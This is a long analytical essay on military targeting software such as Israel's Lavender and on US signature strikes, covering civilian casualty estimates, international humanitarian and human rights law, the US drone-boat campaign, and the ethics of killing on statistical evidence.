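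Bombing homes meant deciding how many relatives and neighbours could die. Kingsley (2024) reported in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, for The New York Times, that at 1 p.m. on 7 October the military leadership issued an order letting mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike, even when the target was one of the lowest-ranking fighters. In earlier wars, officers had often approved a strike only if they concluded that it would hurt no civilians, and the limit rarely reached ten. The officers who spoke to +972 remembered fixed limits of 15 or 20 for each junior suspect, and B. said the number fell to five for a while before rising again. To kill certain senior commanders, the army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths.

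Officers often estimated the number of people in a building without looking at it. According to Kingsley's sources, the military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, compared phone use in each with pre-war levels, and assumed that every building had emptied at the same rate as its sector. If the model showed that 80% of a sector's residents had left, a building that once housed 50 people would be recorded as holding 10, well within a limit of 20. But phones also go silent when the power fails, and people who stay behind tend to crowd together, so the same building might hold 60.

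The estimate could also be hours old by the time the bomb fell. In mid-November 2023 the air force tried to kill a money changer seven hours after anyone had last checked where he was and who was with him. He had left, and the strike killed two women. Officers rarely counted the civilian dead, so they couldn't find out how inaccurate the model was. The CIA's records in Pakistan had the same defect.

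### Twenty seconds each

B. told +972 Magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and dealt with dozens a day. "I had zero added value as a human," he said, apart from being a stamp of approval.

At 20 seconds a name, one person could get through all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At ten minutes a name, it would take about 6,200 hours. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre around the clock early in the war. If each spent eight hours a day solely on these reviews, they could have given every name ten minutes in under three days. Five hours per name, the longest review that the Post reports, would have taken them about 11 weeks. So the army probably had time for a short review of everyone, but not for the kind of investigation it used to carry out on each commander. One officer defended the brief checks by saying that a junior militant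 wasn't worth the manpower, and that in war you accept the software's margin of error.

Checking for a male voice revealed very little, however long it took. The officers reasoned that Hamas's military wing has no women, so any woman on the list had to be a mistake. If a fifth of the 3,700 people wrongly marked were women, removing them would leave 2,960 men and lower the error rate from 10% to about 8%. Even if half were women, the rate would fall only to about 5%. The check could detect that a militant had passed his phone to his wife, but not that he had passed it to his brother, and it did not protect any civilian man whom the software had marked by mistake.

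### The army's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) has published a detailed reply, last updated in October 2026, in which it describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that helps analysts cross-reference existing intelligence (IDF, 2024). The IDF says that an analyst must examine each proposed target independently and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. A commander then decides whether to strike, after an assessment of the civilian harm expected from that attack. Under the rules the IDF describes, neither Lavender nor the Gospel may be the sole basis for choosing a target.

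Part of the IDF's April 2024 reply to the Guardian is hard to believe. The IDF denied using any artificial intelligence that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", but in the 2023 lecture, Unit 8200's head of data science had described a system that rates people by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. He also said that people make the final decisions. The rules that the IDF describes may well exist, and the dispute is mainly about whether officers followed them.

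Two later investigations, each with many more sources than +972's, suggest that some did. People familiar with the process told The Washington Post that the rules had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, and that the army cut this to one at the start of the war. Reviews took from three minutes to five hours. But at times the only requirement was that the target be male, and a soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction.

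Kingsley found similar variation. Some officers would confirm a man as a militant only if they overheard him talking about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three others said that in some units a listing in Lavender was enough. The military replied that this was never policy and that superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone. The three investigations may share some of their unnamed sources. Still, the most likely account is that the quality of review depended heavily on the unit and the week, and that an unknown number of people died after almost no review.

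Elliott, in *Expedient or Reckless?*, tries to reconcile the two versions by suggesting that the military is describing how the tools were designed to work, while the officers are describing how they used them under pressure. As evidence of haste, he cites the air force's announcements, which imply that it struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He guesses that about ten military lawyers were on duty to assess targets at any one time, and doubts that they could have done so properly. Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in a comment that not every target file needs a lawyer's review and that Elliott trusted unnamed sources too much.

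Elliott's distinction between design and use is persuasive, but his figures are weak evidence about Lavender. If ten lawyers divided 36 targets an hour between them, they would have nearly 17 minutes for each. Many of those first targets also came from a bank that analysts had vetted before the war, and the army had not yet given general approval to Lavender's lists. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, judged that the military had used its AI tools more for speed than accuracy. It also warned that nobody can fully check the reports unless the IDF opens its systems to outsiders.

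### Were the commanders or the software responsible?

David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong in Gaza, it was because people had set the wrong rules, not because machines were malfunctioning. Several experts quoted in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* agree. One of them, the technology writer Brian Merchant, argues that AI gives armies a rationale for violence they already wanted to commit.

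Attacking people at home can cause many more civilian deaths than the software's mistakes. An officer who spoke to +972 gave the example of a house containing one Hamas member and ten civilians. If 100 strikes hit such houses, killing everyone inside, and 10% of the targets were wrongly marked, they would kill 90 fighters, 10 wrongly marked people and 1,000 bystanders. Perfect software would prevent ten of the strikes, cutting civilian deaths from 1,010 to 900, or by 11%. Attacking the same 100 people when they were alone would cut civilian deaths to 10, or by 99%. The officer's example was not an average, but the software's mistakes would account for most of the civilian deaths only if the strikes killed fewer than one bystander for every eight targets.

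Finding each man alone would have been slower, and many would have escaped. That is a military reason for bombing homes, but commanders, not software, decided that the advantage was worth up to 20 civilian lives. They did so on 7 October, about two weeks before the reported approval of Lavender's lists.

It's also unclear how many people on the list the army attacked. One officer said that the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. If he was right, the bombing was nearly over by the time of the approval. Another said that everyone Lavender had marked went into the tracking systems a few weeks later. These accounts conflict. The figure of 3,700 is the number of people wrongly marked, not the number killed.

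The software still made a difference, because permission to bomb every junior fighter's home is of little use if the army can't find those homes. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the air force had no targets of military value left after three weeks of bombing in 2014 and ten days in 2021. The shortage limited how many homes the army could bomb, whatever its rules allowed. Automated lists removed that limit. B. said of the change, "Once you go automatic, target generation goes crazy."

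Automation also made it harder for senior officers to see how weak the evidence was. A former official told the Post that reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an analyst or an algorithm. A commander who wanted to apply a stricter standard to software-generated targets would not have known which ones they were.

B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." This is a serious argument, because grieving and angry people are poor judges of whom to kill, and a fixed rule might restrain them. But B.'s unit didn't have a fixed rule, because the officers lowered the threshold whenever they ran short of targets.

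On this evidence, commanders' choices explain most of the civilian deaths in each strike, and the software helps explain how the army could carry out so many strikes.

### The 83% figure

In 2025 the two publications and the Guardian obtained figures from a classified Israeli intelligence database. The database named 47,653 people whom military intelligence considered active in the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, according to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*. By May 2025 it listed 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, 8,900 in all. By then, Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded about 53,000 deaths. If all 8,900 are included in that count, fighters made up 17% of the dead and everyone else 83%.

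The result depends on how many dead fighters the database missed and how many deaths the ministry missed:

| Assumption | Civilian share of the dead |
|---|---|
| Only the 7,330 certain deaths were fighters | 86% |
| All 8,900 certain and probable deaths were fighters | 83% |
| Another 5,000 of the recorded dead were fighters nobody had identified | 74% |
| 20,000 of the recorded dead were fighters, the number the outgoing chief of staff gave in January 2025 | 62% |
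| 8,900 fighters died, and the ministry missed 20,000 deaths, all civilian | 88% |

The 5,000 and the 20,000 missed deaths are guesses. Intelligence sources agreed that the database left out fighters the army had killed but could not name, and people who had fought without belonging to either group. Counting them would lower the civilian share. Recent studies also suggest that the ministry missed many deaths, possibly tens of thousands. That would raise the civilian share if most of those people were civilians, and lower it if enough were fighters. Some of the 8,900 may be under rubble or in tunnels and missing from the ministry's count, in which case fewer of the 53,000 were fighters.

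Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, claimed in 2024 that about one civilian had died for every fighter. For that ratio to hold among the 53,000 dead, they would have to include about 17,600 fighters besides the 8,900 the army had listed.

The army's higher public figures probably came in part from field commanders' reports of whom they had killed. "People are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death," said an intelligence source who had accompanied the troops. The American EKIA label had a similar effect. The database was stricter because each person it listed as certainly dead was linked to a specific piece of intelligence, so it is more likely to undercount fighters than to overcount them.

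The army confirmed that the database exists and did not dispute the figures when it first responded to +972. Three weeks later, after the Guardian asked about the same data, the army said it wanted to rephrase its answer and called the figures incorrect, but gave no others. This unexplained reversal is weak evidence against the calculation, but outsiders have only the totals and cannot check the names.

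None of this measures how accurate Lavender was. The 53,000 deaths cover 19 months of war, including ground fighting and attacks on tunnels, tower blocks and senior commanders, while the reported mass use of Lavender against junior suspects came early in that period. The database is also separate from Lavender's list, and the army reportedly compiled it from the armed groups' own documents. The 83% combines people the army mistook for fighters with people who died because they were near one. Even if Lavender had never made a mistake, strikes that each killed one fighter and ten civilians at home would have produced a civilian share of 91%.

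## When is a pattern of behaviour a lawful ground for killing?

A person can match a target description perfectly and still be protected by law. Lavender's training examples reportedly included civil defence workers, so even software that reproduced those examples without error would have marked people whom an army may not bomb. An army may attack people whose identities it does not know because of their behaviour, but only if that behaviour makes them lawful targets and the evidence for it is good enough. Some of the signatures that US officials have described could never make someone a lawful target. Judging by what the US government has disclosed, the behaviour behind its strikes on suspected drug boats does not do so either.

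### Whom an army may attack

The basic rule of international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs armed conflict, is distinction. Attackers must tell fighters from civilians and aim only at fighters and military objects. The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it, but Greenawalt (2018), in *Targeted Capture*, notes that the country has adopted the treaty's rules on the conduct of hostilities as US law. There is also broad agreement that these rules reflect customary law, which binds every state.

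Enemy soldiers are lawful targets because of their status, even when asleep or doing office work. Civilians are protected "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Al-Qaeda and the Taliban have no formal enlistment that outsiders can see, so whether a signature strike is lawful depends almost entirely on what counts as taking a direct part.

The usual starting point is the 2009 guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), under which an act counts as direct participation in hostilities if it meets three conditions. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or to cause death, injury or destruction. The harm must follow directly from the act or from an operation the act is part of. The act must also be intended to help one side against the other. Planting a roadside bomb meets these conditions, but selling grain to the man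 who plants it does not because the harm is too many steps away from the sale.

If civilians who fight could be attacked only while taking part in hostilities, a full-time fighter would regain protection every time he went home. To prevent this, the ICRC treats members of an armed group as lawful targets at all times if they have a continuous combat function, meaning a lasting role in fighting or in planning and commanding attacks. It counts the group's cooks, recruiters and fundraisers as civilians. The US military's manual is broader and allows attacks on anyone who belongs to an armed group, much as an army's cook can be attacked because he is a soldier.

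Anwar al-Awlaki's case shows how much this inquiry depends on knowing the person. Preaching against the United States is not fighting, but *Who May Be Killed* (Chesney 2011) recounts the US government's allegation that Awlaki had become an operational leader who recruited people and directed them in specific acts of violence. If that was true, he had a continuous combat function. Lawyers could argue about whether he did because they knew his name and years of his history. When the target is an unknown man on a road, an analyst has to infer a lasting role from a few hours or days of video.

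Under Article 50(1) of the protocol, an attacker must treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. The American habit of recording unidentified dead men as enemies reversed this presumption. The article governs decisions to attack, not the records made afterwards, but officials who presumed the dead were enemies are unlikely to have presumed the same men were civilians before the strike.

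Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, to choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that they were wrong. What is feasible depends on the time available. The team that followed the white Corolla in Kabul had eight hours, which was probably enough to identify the building where its driver spent most of the day.

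An attack on a lawful target can be lawful even if civilians are nearby. The attacker must weigh the expected harm to them against the military advantage, and may not attack if the harm would be excessive. It therefore matters a great deal whether the attacker classes a dead man as a mistaken target or as a bystander.

### The stricter rules outside war

All these permissions require an armed conflict. Without one, human rights law applies, and it forbids states to take life arbitrarily. *Resiliency and Fragility* (Ohlin, 2026), a lecture on recent US uses of force, calls lethal force in peacetime "the exception, not the rule". The police must arrest a suspect if they can, and may kill only someone who poses an imminent danger.

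The European Court of Human Rights applied this standard in *McCann* (1995), after British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army. The soldiers believed the three were about to set off a car bomb by remote control, but the suspects were unarmed and the car held no bomb. The court accepted that the soldiers had honestly believed what their superiors told them, but it still found, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life, partly because those who planned the operation had not allowed for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong.

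Few signatures could meet the human rights law test. A fighter asleep in a known training camp is a lawful target in war, but outside war he poses no imminent threat while he sleeps. Even people building a car bomb in Pakistan could lawfully be killed only if an attack was imminent and nobody could stop them by other means. Heller concludes that most signature strikes that IHL permits would violate human rights law.

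A reader of Heller's draft on Opinio Juris objected to the claim that a single bystander's death would make a strike unlawful because human rights law does not weigh civilian deaths against military advantage. The reader asked whether an accidental death in an ordinary police operation would also be unlawful. It probably would not be, but the comparison applies only to accidental deaths. A government that fires a missile into a compound expecting to kill a bystander is in a different position from a police officer whose bullet goes astray.

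The United States has avoided these limits by maintaining that it is at war with al-Qaeda, the Taliban and associated forces wherever they are. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, urged Washington to keep affirming its authority to target threats "wherever they may be found". Greenawalt cites some scholars who doubt that al-Qaeda was organised enough to be a party to a war, or that a war in Afghanistan extends to a country with no fighting. *Article 51 Self-Defence Against Individuals* goes further, describing how states have stretched the idea of armed conflict to escape the ban on arbitrary killing. In *The Geography of the Battlefield*, Daskal (2013) looks for a compromise that keeps the law of war but limits killing more tightly outside "hot" conflict zones.

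The case for applying wartime rules is fairly strong in the Pakistani border region, which Taliban fighters used as a base for the war in Afghanistan. It gets weaker with distance from any fighting. A state's right of self-defence may excuse intruding on another country's territory, but the state still needs a separate justification for killing someone there, Heller stressed in a lecture reported by the UCLA International Institute (2013).

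### Heller's two tests

Assuming that IHL applies, Heller considers a signature strike lawful only if it passes two tests. The signature must be legally adequate, meaning that anyone who fits it is a lawful target. The evidence must also be adequate to show that the people targeted fit it.

He collected 14 signatures from press reports and official statements, and sorted them by the legal test:

| Heller's verdict | Reported signatures |
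|---|---|
| Adequate | Planning attacks; transporting weapons; handling explosives; being in an al-Qaeda compound; being in an al-Qaeda training camp |
| Depends on the facts | Armed men travelling towards a conflict; operating a training camp; training to join al-Qaeda; "facilitating" terrorism; using a rest area |
| Inadequate | Being a military-age male in an area of known terrorist activity; consorting with known militants; armed men in trucks in an area al-Qaeda controls; a "suspicious" camp in such an area |

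A pickup carrying rocket launchers to fighters at the front easily meets the legal test, because delivering weapons for use in a battle is part of the battle. But the drone's crew would have to establish that the long objects under the tarpaulin are weapons and that the men are taking them to an armed group, which is difficult. Heller specified that being armed is not enough, since nearly all men in Yemen are. The crew over Uruzgan saw cylindrical objects and perhaps one or two rifles, so even this legally sound signature would not have justified that attack.

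Similarly, if al-Qaeda uses a mainly civilian compound for military purposes, the compound is a lawful target only while that use continues. The hostages killed in 2015 were in a real al-Qaeda compound, which was a lawful target, but they were still civilians.

Even if the crew can count the rifles of the armed men in trucks and nobody disputes that al-Qaeda controls the district, the men could still be tribesmen going to a wedding or guards for a merchant. Al-Qaeda's control of a district doesn't make the people who live there its fighters. A better camera would only confirm these facts, which are not sufficient grounds for killing. "Consorting with known militants" fails in the same way. It accurately described the Al Jazeera reporter Ahmad Zaidan and the elders at Datta Khel who had four Taliban guests.

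The military-age male signature is the weakest, since it consists of a person's sex, apparent age and location. Heller called it a remnant of the Vietnam War. In *Signature Strikes* (Opinio Juris, 2012), he had placed the reported rule for counting such men as combatants next to a quotation from William Calley, the lieutenant whose orders led to the My Lai massacre.

"Facilitating" shows why some signatures depend on the facts. Two drivers who each visit a militant compound every Thursday would look the same from the air, even if one was delivering ammunition during a battle and the other was delivering rice. On Heller's account, the first takes a direct part in hostilities, as would a guide or someone gathering military intelligence in enemy territory. The second remains a civilian because, like a propagandist or a financier, he helps sustain the war without fighting in it. CNAS (2013),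 a Washington think tank, cited Heller's distinctions when it doubted that IHL allowed attacks on everyone who supports a terrorist group's infrastructure. Under the broader American view, the rice driver could be a target if he belonged to the group, but an analyst would need evidence that he was a member and not just paid to drive.

Heller doubted that the United States usually had such evidence. To confirm membership, analysts need to track a person over time and combine intercepted communications with human sources. Most signature strikes hit low- and middle-level militants, who rarely justify that effort, and the CIA probably had few human sources in the areas where the strikes took place. Heller was inferring this from outside the government, which may have had more evidence than he supposed. But it kept both the signatures and the evidence secret, so nobody could show that he was wrong.

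Geographical Imaginations pointed out that Heller's examples came mostly from CIA strikes in Pakistan, whereas much more is known about evidence from military strikes in Afghanistan. It added that named targets can fail the evidence test too. On 2 September 2010, after days of surveillance, aircraft bombed a convoy in Takhar province, and the NATO-led force announced that it had killed Muhammad Amin, the Taliban's deputy shadow governor. Amin was a lawful target if he commanded attacks. But the researcher Kate Clark found that the dead man was Zabet Amanullah, the election agent of a parliamentary candidate, and that nine campaign workers had died with him. "We were not tracking the names," Clark was told, "we were targeting the telephones."

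Heller's tests also usefully divide responsibility between the person who writes the signature and the person who watches the video. The writer has already decided, perhaps months before, whether the behaviour is a lawful ground for killing, so the reviewer can only judge whether the evidence shows that behaviour. A conscientious reviewer who confirms that every man in the truck has a rifle is therefore confirming an unlawful reason to kill. The same would be true of a target profile in an autonomous weapon.

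Criminal courts have some experience of judging people who write such criteria. Heller thought that some strikes might amount to crimes against humanity, but a lawyer who replied to him on Opinio Juris agreed that prosecuting a drone operator would probably not succeed. The lawyer suggested looking instead at the people who started the programme. He cited the trial of German commanders after the Second World War, where the evidence against General Walter Warlimont included his spurious criteria for when to kill captured Allied commandos. The lawyer conceded that the intention to kill protected people was much clearer in that case.

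### Uniforms and tanks are signatures too

Attackers in signature strikes don't know their targets' names, but defenders of the practice rightly point out that soldiers hardly ever do. An artillery crew shelling a trench doesn't know who is in it, and a pilot recognises a tank by its shape. A uniform is an observable pattern that marks a stranger as a target, and nobody calls an ordinary battle unlawful because the soldiers don't know each other's names.

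Defenders of signature strikes can also argue that behaviour is the only way left to identify Al-Qaeda and Taliban fighters, who dress like the people around them, partly so that their enemies can't pick them out. If only a uniform could identify a target, an armed group could make all its members immune by not wearing one, and the law would reward conduct that puts civilians in danger. A drone crew that watches a camp for three days may also know far more about the people in it than the artillery crew learns about those in the trench.

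All of this is right about names. Not knowing who someone is doesn't make an attack unlawful, and Heller never argues that it does. The comparison is also close for the stricter signatures, since firing a mortar identifies men as fighters at least as clearly as a uniform would.

The looser signatures are different because civilians fit them too. Armies issue uniforms so that others will recognise their members, and a civilian can stay safe by not wearing one. Rifles and pickup trucks don't serve that purpose for al-Qaeda in Yemen. People there have their own reasons for carrying a gun or travelling in a group, and they can't know which combination of habits an analyst in another country finds suspicious. A rifle might reliably indicate a fighter in an evacuated town but be nearly worthless as evidence fifty kilometres away.

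Soldiers in uniform also know that they are targets, so they know when to surrender. Ohlin explains that a surrender takes effect only when the attacker perceives it, and attackers have a duty to look for one only when that is reasonable. This already makes it hard for a soldier under a bomber to surrender, and someone who doesn't know that he matches a signature has no reason to try.

Article 50(1) puts the risk of error on the attacker when civilians and fighters are hard to tell apart, even if the fighters are to blame for hiding among civilians. If an army could kill anyone it was unable to distinguish from a fighter, civilians would lose their protection because fighters chose to dress like them.

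### How certain must an attacker be?

No treaty specifies how much doubt is too much. The threshold can't be any doubt at all, or no army could fire at a distance. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, it declared that Article 50(1) applies only where "substantial doubt" remains, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. The ICRC's guidance calls for as much certainty as an attacker can reasonably achieve in the circumstances, which is less than a criminal court would need.

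The usual legal test is reasonable belief. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over the sniping and shelling of Sarajevo. It held that a soldier may not attack a person unless the information available makes it reasonable to believe that the person is a combatant. The Israeli Supreme Court used stronger language in its 2006 ruling on targeted killings, which put a heavy burden of proof on the army and required thoroughly verified information about the target's identity and activity.

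What counts as reasonable depends on the time available and the danger. The law makes allowance for a soldier under fire, who may have two seconds to decide whether to shoot a figure in a doorway. A drone crew that is not under fire can keep watching, so the test should be applied strictly to a signature strike on a remote compound. In Kabul, a second bomb at the airport could have killed hundreds, so it was reasonable to accept more doubt than usual, but not to skip checks that the team had time for.

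The test also depends only on what the attacker knew or should have found out beforehand, which is how an investigator could find that a strike killed ten innocent people and broke no law. The same rule should apply when a strike happens to kill someone on a target list. Common Dreams' *Drone War Doctrine We Still Know Nothing About* (2013) cites a former military official's claim that the CIA usually had no idea that the people on its list were present when it killed them. Such luck may have been useful to the CIA, but it cannot justify the decision to fire.

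In its 2016 military manual, the United States denied that customary law required attackers to presume that people were civilians. It reversed this position in a July 2023 revision, telling commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates that they are lawful targets.

On paper, American policy had by then been much stricter than American law for a decade. Obama's 2013 rules required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no non-combatant would be hurt. Because this standard was policy rather than law, it was easy to limit or withdraw. It applied only outside "areas of active hostilities", so it did not cover Afghanistan. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2015 that Obama had exempted the CIA's campaign in Pakistan from another of the 2013 rules, which required that a target pose an imminent threat to Americans.

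In 2017, the Trump administration replaced the rules. It dropped the requirement of an imminent threat to Americans and let officials approve plans for a whole country instead of vetting each target in Washington. The general standard was still near certainty that civilians would not be harmed. But the New York Times reported in 2021 that the plans for some countries applied that standard only to women and children, and required only "reasonable certainty" for adult men. A man could therefore have less protection than his wife in the same house, because men were assumed more likely to be fighters.

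Joe Biden restored the requirement of near certainty on both points in October 2022 and required the president's approval for most targets. In February 2025, soon after Trump returned to office, CBS News reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had eased the limits again and given commanders more authority to approve strikes. The administration did not announce what level of certainty commanders would need.

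A numerical threshold would at least be clearer than "reasonable" or "near". The closest example in practice is the 90% accuracy that Israeli officers reported for Lavender, which the army apparently considered high enough to approve the lists. But that figure measured how accurately Lavender identified affiliation with Hamas, which is not the same as being a lawful target.

Article 50(1) requires a judgement about each person. Suppose each of ten men in a camp has a 90% chance of being a fighter, and the chances are independent. An attacker who kills all ten can expect to kill nine fighters and one civilian, and there is only about a 35% chance that all ten are fighters. If a commander treats the expected civilian as a bystander and weighs his death against the gain from killing nine fighters, instead of judging each man separately, the rule of distinction has no force of its own, because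 a big enough military gain could justify almost any rate of misidentification.

A numerical minimum for certainty might supplement the duty to verify, but not replace it. An attacker who was 90% certain of a target and could reach 99% by watching for another hour would still have to watch.

### The boats

Heller's tests are unusually easy to apply to the American campaign against alleged drug boats, because officials have described the signature in public. After a strike in June 2026, US Southern Command said that designated terrorist organisations operated the boat, and that intelligence had confirmed it was "transiting along known narco-trafficking routes" and taking part in trafficking (Xinhua, *1 killed following U.S. strike on alleged drug boat in eastern Pacific*, 2026).

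The full legal justification for the strikes, set out in a memo by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, is still secret. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and two other groups sued to obtain the memo. On 30 September 2026 a federal judge found that the Defense Department had treated it as its "effective law and policy" for the strikes, according to the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026). He ordered the government to give him the memo so he could decide whether to release it. In November the two sides were still arguing over whether it was protected as confidential advice to the president (Kalmbacher, *ACLU says Trump admin 'abrogated' all its own excuses*, 2026).

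The argument is known in outline. The administration told Congress in 2025 that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels it had designated as terrorist organisations. According to the New York Times, the memo treats the drugs as a military target because the cartels sell them to fund their side of the war. On this view, the government needs to identify the boat and its cargo, and the crew's names hardly matter.

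Ohlin thinks the argument fails at the start because there is no armed conflict, which requires intense fighting between organised parties. A drug gang could be such a party if it launched armed attacks on the United States, but he finds insufficient evidence that the people in the boats belonged to one that did. Smuggling drugs is a crime for which states arrest and try people, however many people the drugs later kill. In *America's War on Drug Smugglers at Sea Is Unlawful* (2026), Chamberlin, Lusk and McNamara likewise call the campaign an unlawful expansion of military force into law enforcement. Human rights groups describe the deaths as extrajudicial killings (The Straits Times, *US military says it struck vessel in Eastern Pacific, killing two*, 2026).

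The administration has weakened its claim to wartime powers against the boat crews by arguing that they can't fight back. Officials reportedly told Congress that the strikes were not "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law that limits a president's use of force without congressional approval, because the crews could not endanger American troops. Techdirt's *Trump OLC On Boat Strikes* (2025) mocked this as a claim that the less of a threat people pose, the more justified the government is in killing them. The administration isn't strictly contradicting itself, since "hostilities" in an American statute need not mean the same as "armed conflict" in international law, and the Obama administration made a similar argument about Libya in 2011.

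Even if there were a war and every boat were full of cocaine, the signature would still be legally inadequate for killing the crew. Carrying goods that will later raise money is financing, which Heller counts among the "war-sustaining activities" that do not change a person's civilian status. The United States takes a broader view of which objects it may target, and has attacked oil that paid for Islamic State's war. But before bombing the group's tanker trucks in November 2015, American aircraft dropped leaflets telling the drivers, who were civilians, to run. If the same theory covers drugs, the crews are civilians too, unless the government can show that they were fighters. The government would then have to justify killing civilians to destroy a cargo that the Coast Guard could often seize.

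The evidence is harder to judge because it is secret. Fishing boats use the same waters as smugglers, so a boat's route proves little by itself, but the military may also have informants or intercepts about particular boats. The best public comparison is with Coast Guard searches. Senator Rand Paul said in October 2025 that the Coast Guard finds no drugs on about a quarter of the boats it boards. By 1 December 2026 the campaign had destroyed at least 81 vessels, according to Rios and colleagues. At the Coast Guard's rate, about 20 would have carried no drugs. The true number could be much lower if the military attacks only in the clearest cases.

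Survivors should make the evidence easier to test, since they can be questioned and tried. Representative Sara Jacobs said after a briefing in October 2025 that officials had not held or prosecuted survivors because they could not meet the burden of proof. This raises the suspicion that killing was the easier option, though it doesn't show that the men were innocent, because courts demand more proof than armies do. Greenawalt argues that even in war, military necessity does not permit killing someone to avoid the obligations of capture and trial. This view is contested, and the Pentagon's manual rejects any general duty to use less harmful means than killing. Outside war, the duty to arrest is the normal rule, so there is no such dispute.

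Public anger has centred on the follow-up strikes, especially one on 2 September 2025 that killed two men clinging to the wreck of the first boat. IHL forbids attacks on people who can no longer fight because of injury or who have effectively surrendered. Ohlin thinks some of the follow-up strikes broke that rule and others did not, depending on the facts. He regrets that the argument over them drew attention away from the first strikes, which he thinks were already illegal.

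## Is it wrong to kill on statistical evidence, even when the odds are good?

A thousand people attended an event at a stadium, but only ten bought tickets. John was in the crowd. The chance that he got in without paying is 99%, yet hardly anyone thinks a court should convict him on that figure alone. If the court had a video of John climbing the fence, and such videos were also right 99% of the time, most people would accept a conviction.

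*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) discusses this case along with another about a bus that causes harm. If a witness who is right about 70% of the time says the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company, a court will accept her evidence. If there is no witness but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area, the court usually won't find against it. The chance of a mistake is about 30% either way, so it is puzzling that the law treats the two kinds of evidence differently.

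Signature strikes raise the same puzzle with much higher stakes. If it is wrong to convict John just because 99% of the crowd didn't pay, it seems worse to kill a man just because 99% of the men who fit his description are fighters.

### Evidence that would look the same either way

Enoch and colleagues explain the difference using the idea of sensitivity from the theory of knowledge. A belief is sensitive if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. Someone with a ticket in a million-to-one lottery doesn't know from the odds alone that it lost, because the odds would be the same if it had won. If they check the numbers in a newspaper, they do know, even if misprints make the chance of error just as large, because the paper would probably have printed different numbers had the ticket won. The evidence against John is like the lottery odds. If he had bought a ticket to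 the stadium, nearly everyone else there would still have been a gatecrasher, and the court would still have convicted him.

This test sorts the reported signatures rather well. Being a military-age male in an area of known terrorist activity fails it completely, since a farmer would have the same age, sex and address. Firing a mortar passes, because a man who wasn't a fighter almost certainly wouldn't be doing it. Phone data passes for some people and fails for others. Most people would have scored low on SKYNET if they weren't couriers. But a lorry driver who carried messages for al-Qaeda would have driven the same roads if he had carried none, so an analyst could infer very little from his score about whether he carried any.

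Even so, Enoch and colleagues don't think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. They imagine you choosing between two legal systems for your children, one that convicts only on evidence that gives the courts knowledge and another that uses less respectable evidence but convicts fewer innocent people. They write that preferring the first would be a kind of fetishism.

The same reasoning gives the best argument for targeting software. If analysts who pick targets by eye are wrong 10% of the time and a classifier is wrong 5% of the time, a parent living under the drones should want the army to use the classifier. The human record is also not hard to beat. Renic and Schwarz, who oppose autonomous weapons, cite in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) research by Larry Lewis that attributes close to half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification.

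This argument works if the number of strikes stays the same. But 100 strikes with a 10% error rate hit 10 wrong people, and 1,000 strikes with a 5% error rate hit 50. The parent should care about the total, and in Gaza the software mainly let the army strike far more often.

Enoch and colleagues find a practical reason for courts to distrust statistics. If 98% of the crowd are gatecrashing and the court convicts on that basis, John will be convicted whether or not he pays, so the threat of conviction gives him no reason to pay. Something similar could happen in a war. If strikes kill 5% of the fighters in a valley each year and 4% of the other young men, staying out of the fighting lowers a young man's yearly risk of being killed by a strike by only one percentage point. We would need evidence to know whether this drove anyone to join the Taliban, and the answer would depend on what people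 there believed the drones were looking for.

War also differs from a trial in that the attacker is trying to prevent harm, not to punish anyone. Enoch and colleagues give the example of avoiding a deli's sandwiches because of its track record, which nobody objects to. But someone who skips a good sandwich bears the loss himself, while an attacker's mistake harms someone else.

### Judging a man by his group

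A more common complaint is that relying on statistics means treating a person as a member of a group and not as an individual. Enoch and colleagues reject this for courts, because a court that relies on statistics still punishes people for the crime and not for belonging to a suspicious class. The eyewitness's evidence also places the bus in a group, the buses she has identified, about 30% of which belong to other companies.

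The objection to killing on statistical evidence is even harder to sustain in war, where armies may attack soldiers for their status alone. All targeting also involves probabilities. A military lawyer writes in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DOD Manual Revision* that doubt "almost always exists in targeting operations". A principle against killing on probabilities would forbid nearly every shot in every war, including wars most people consider justified.

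A narrower version of the complaint is more convincing. Even if 99% is the right figure for men who fit a description, an attacker may be able to learn more about this particular man, and killing him without trying to find out treats his life carelessly.

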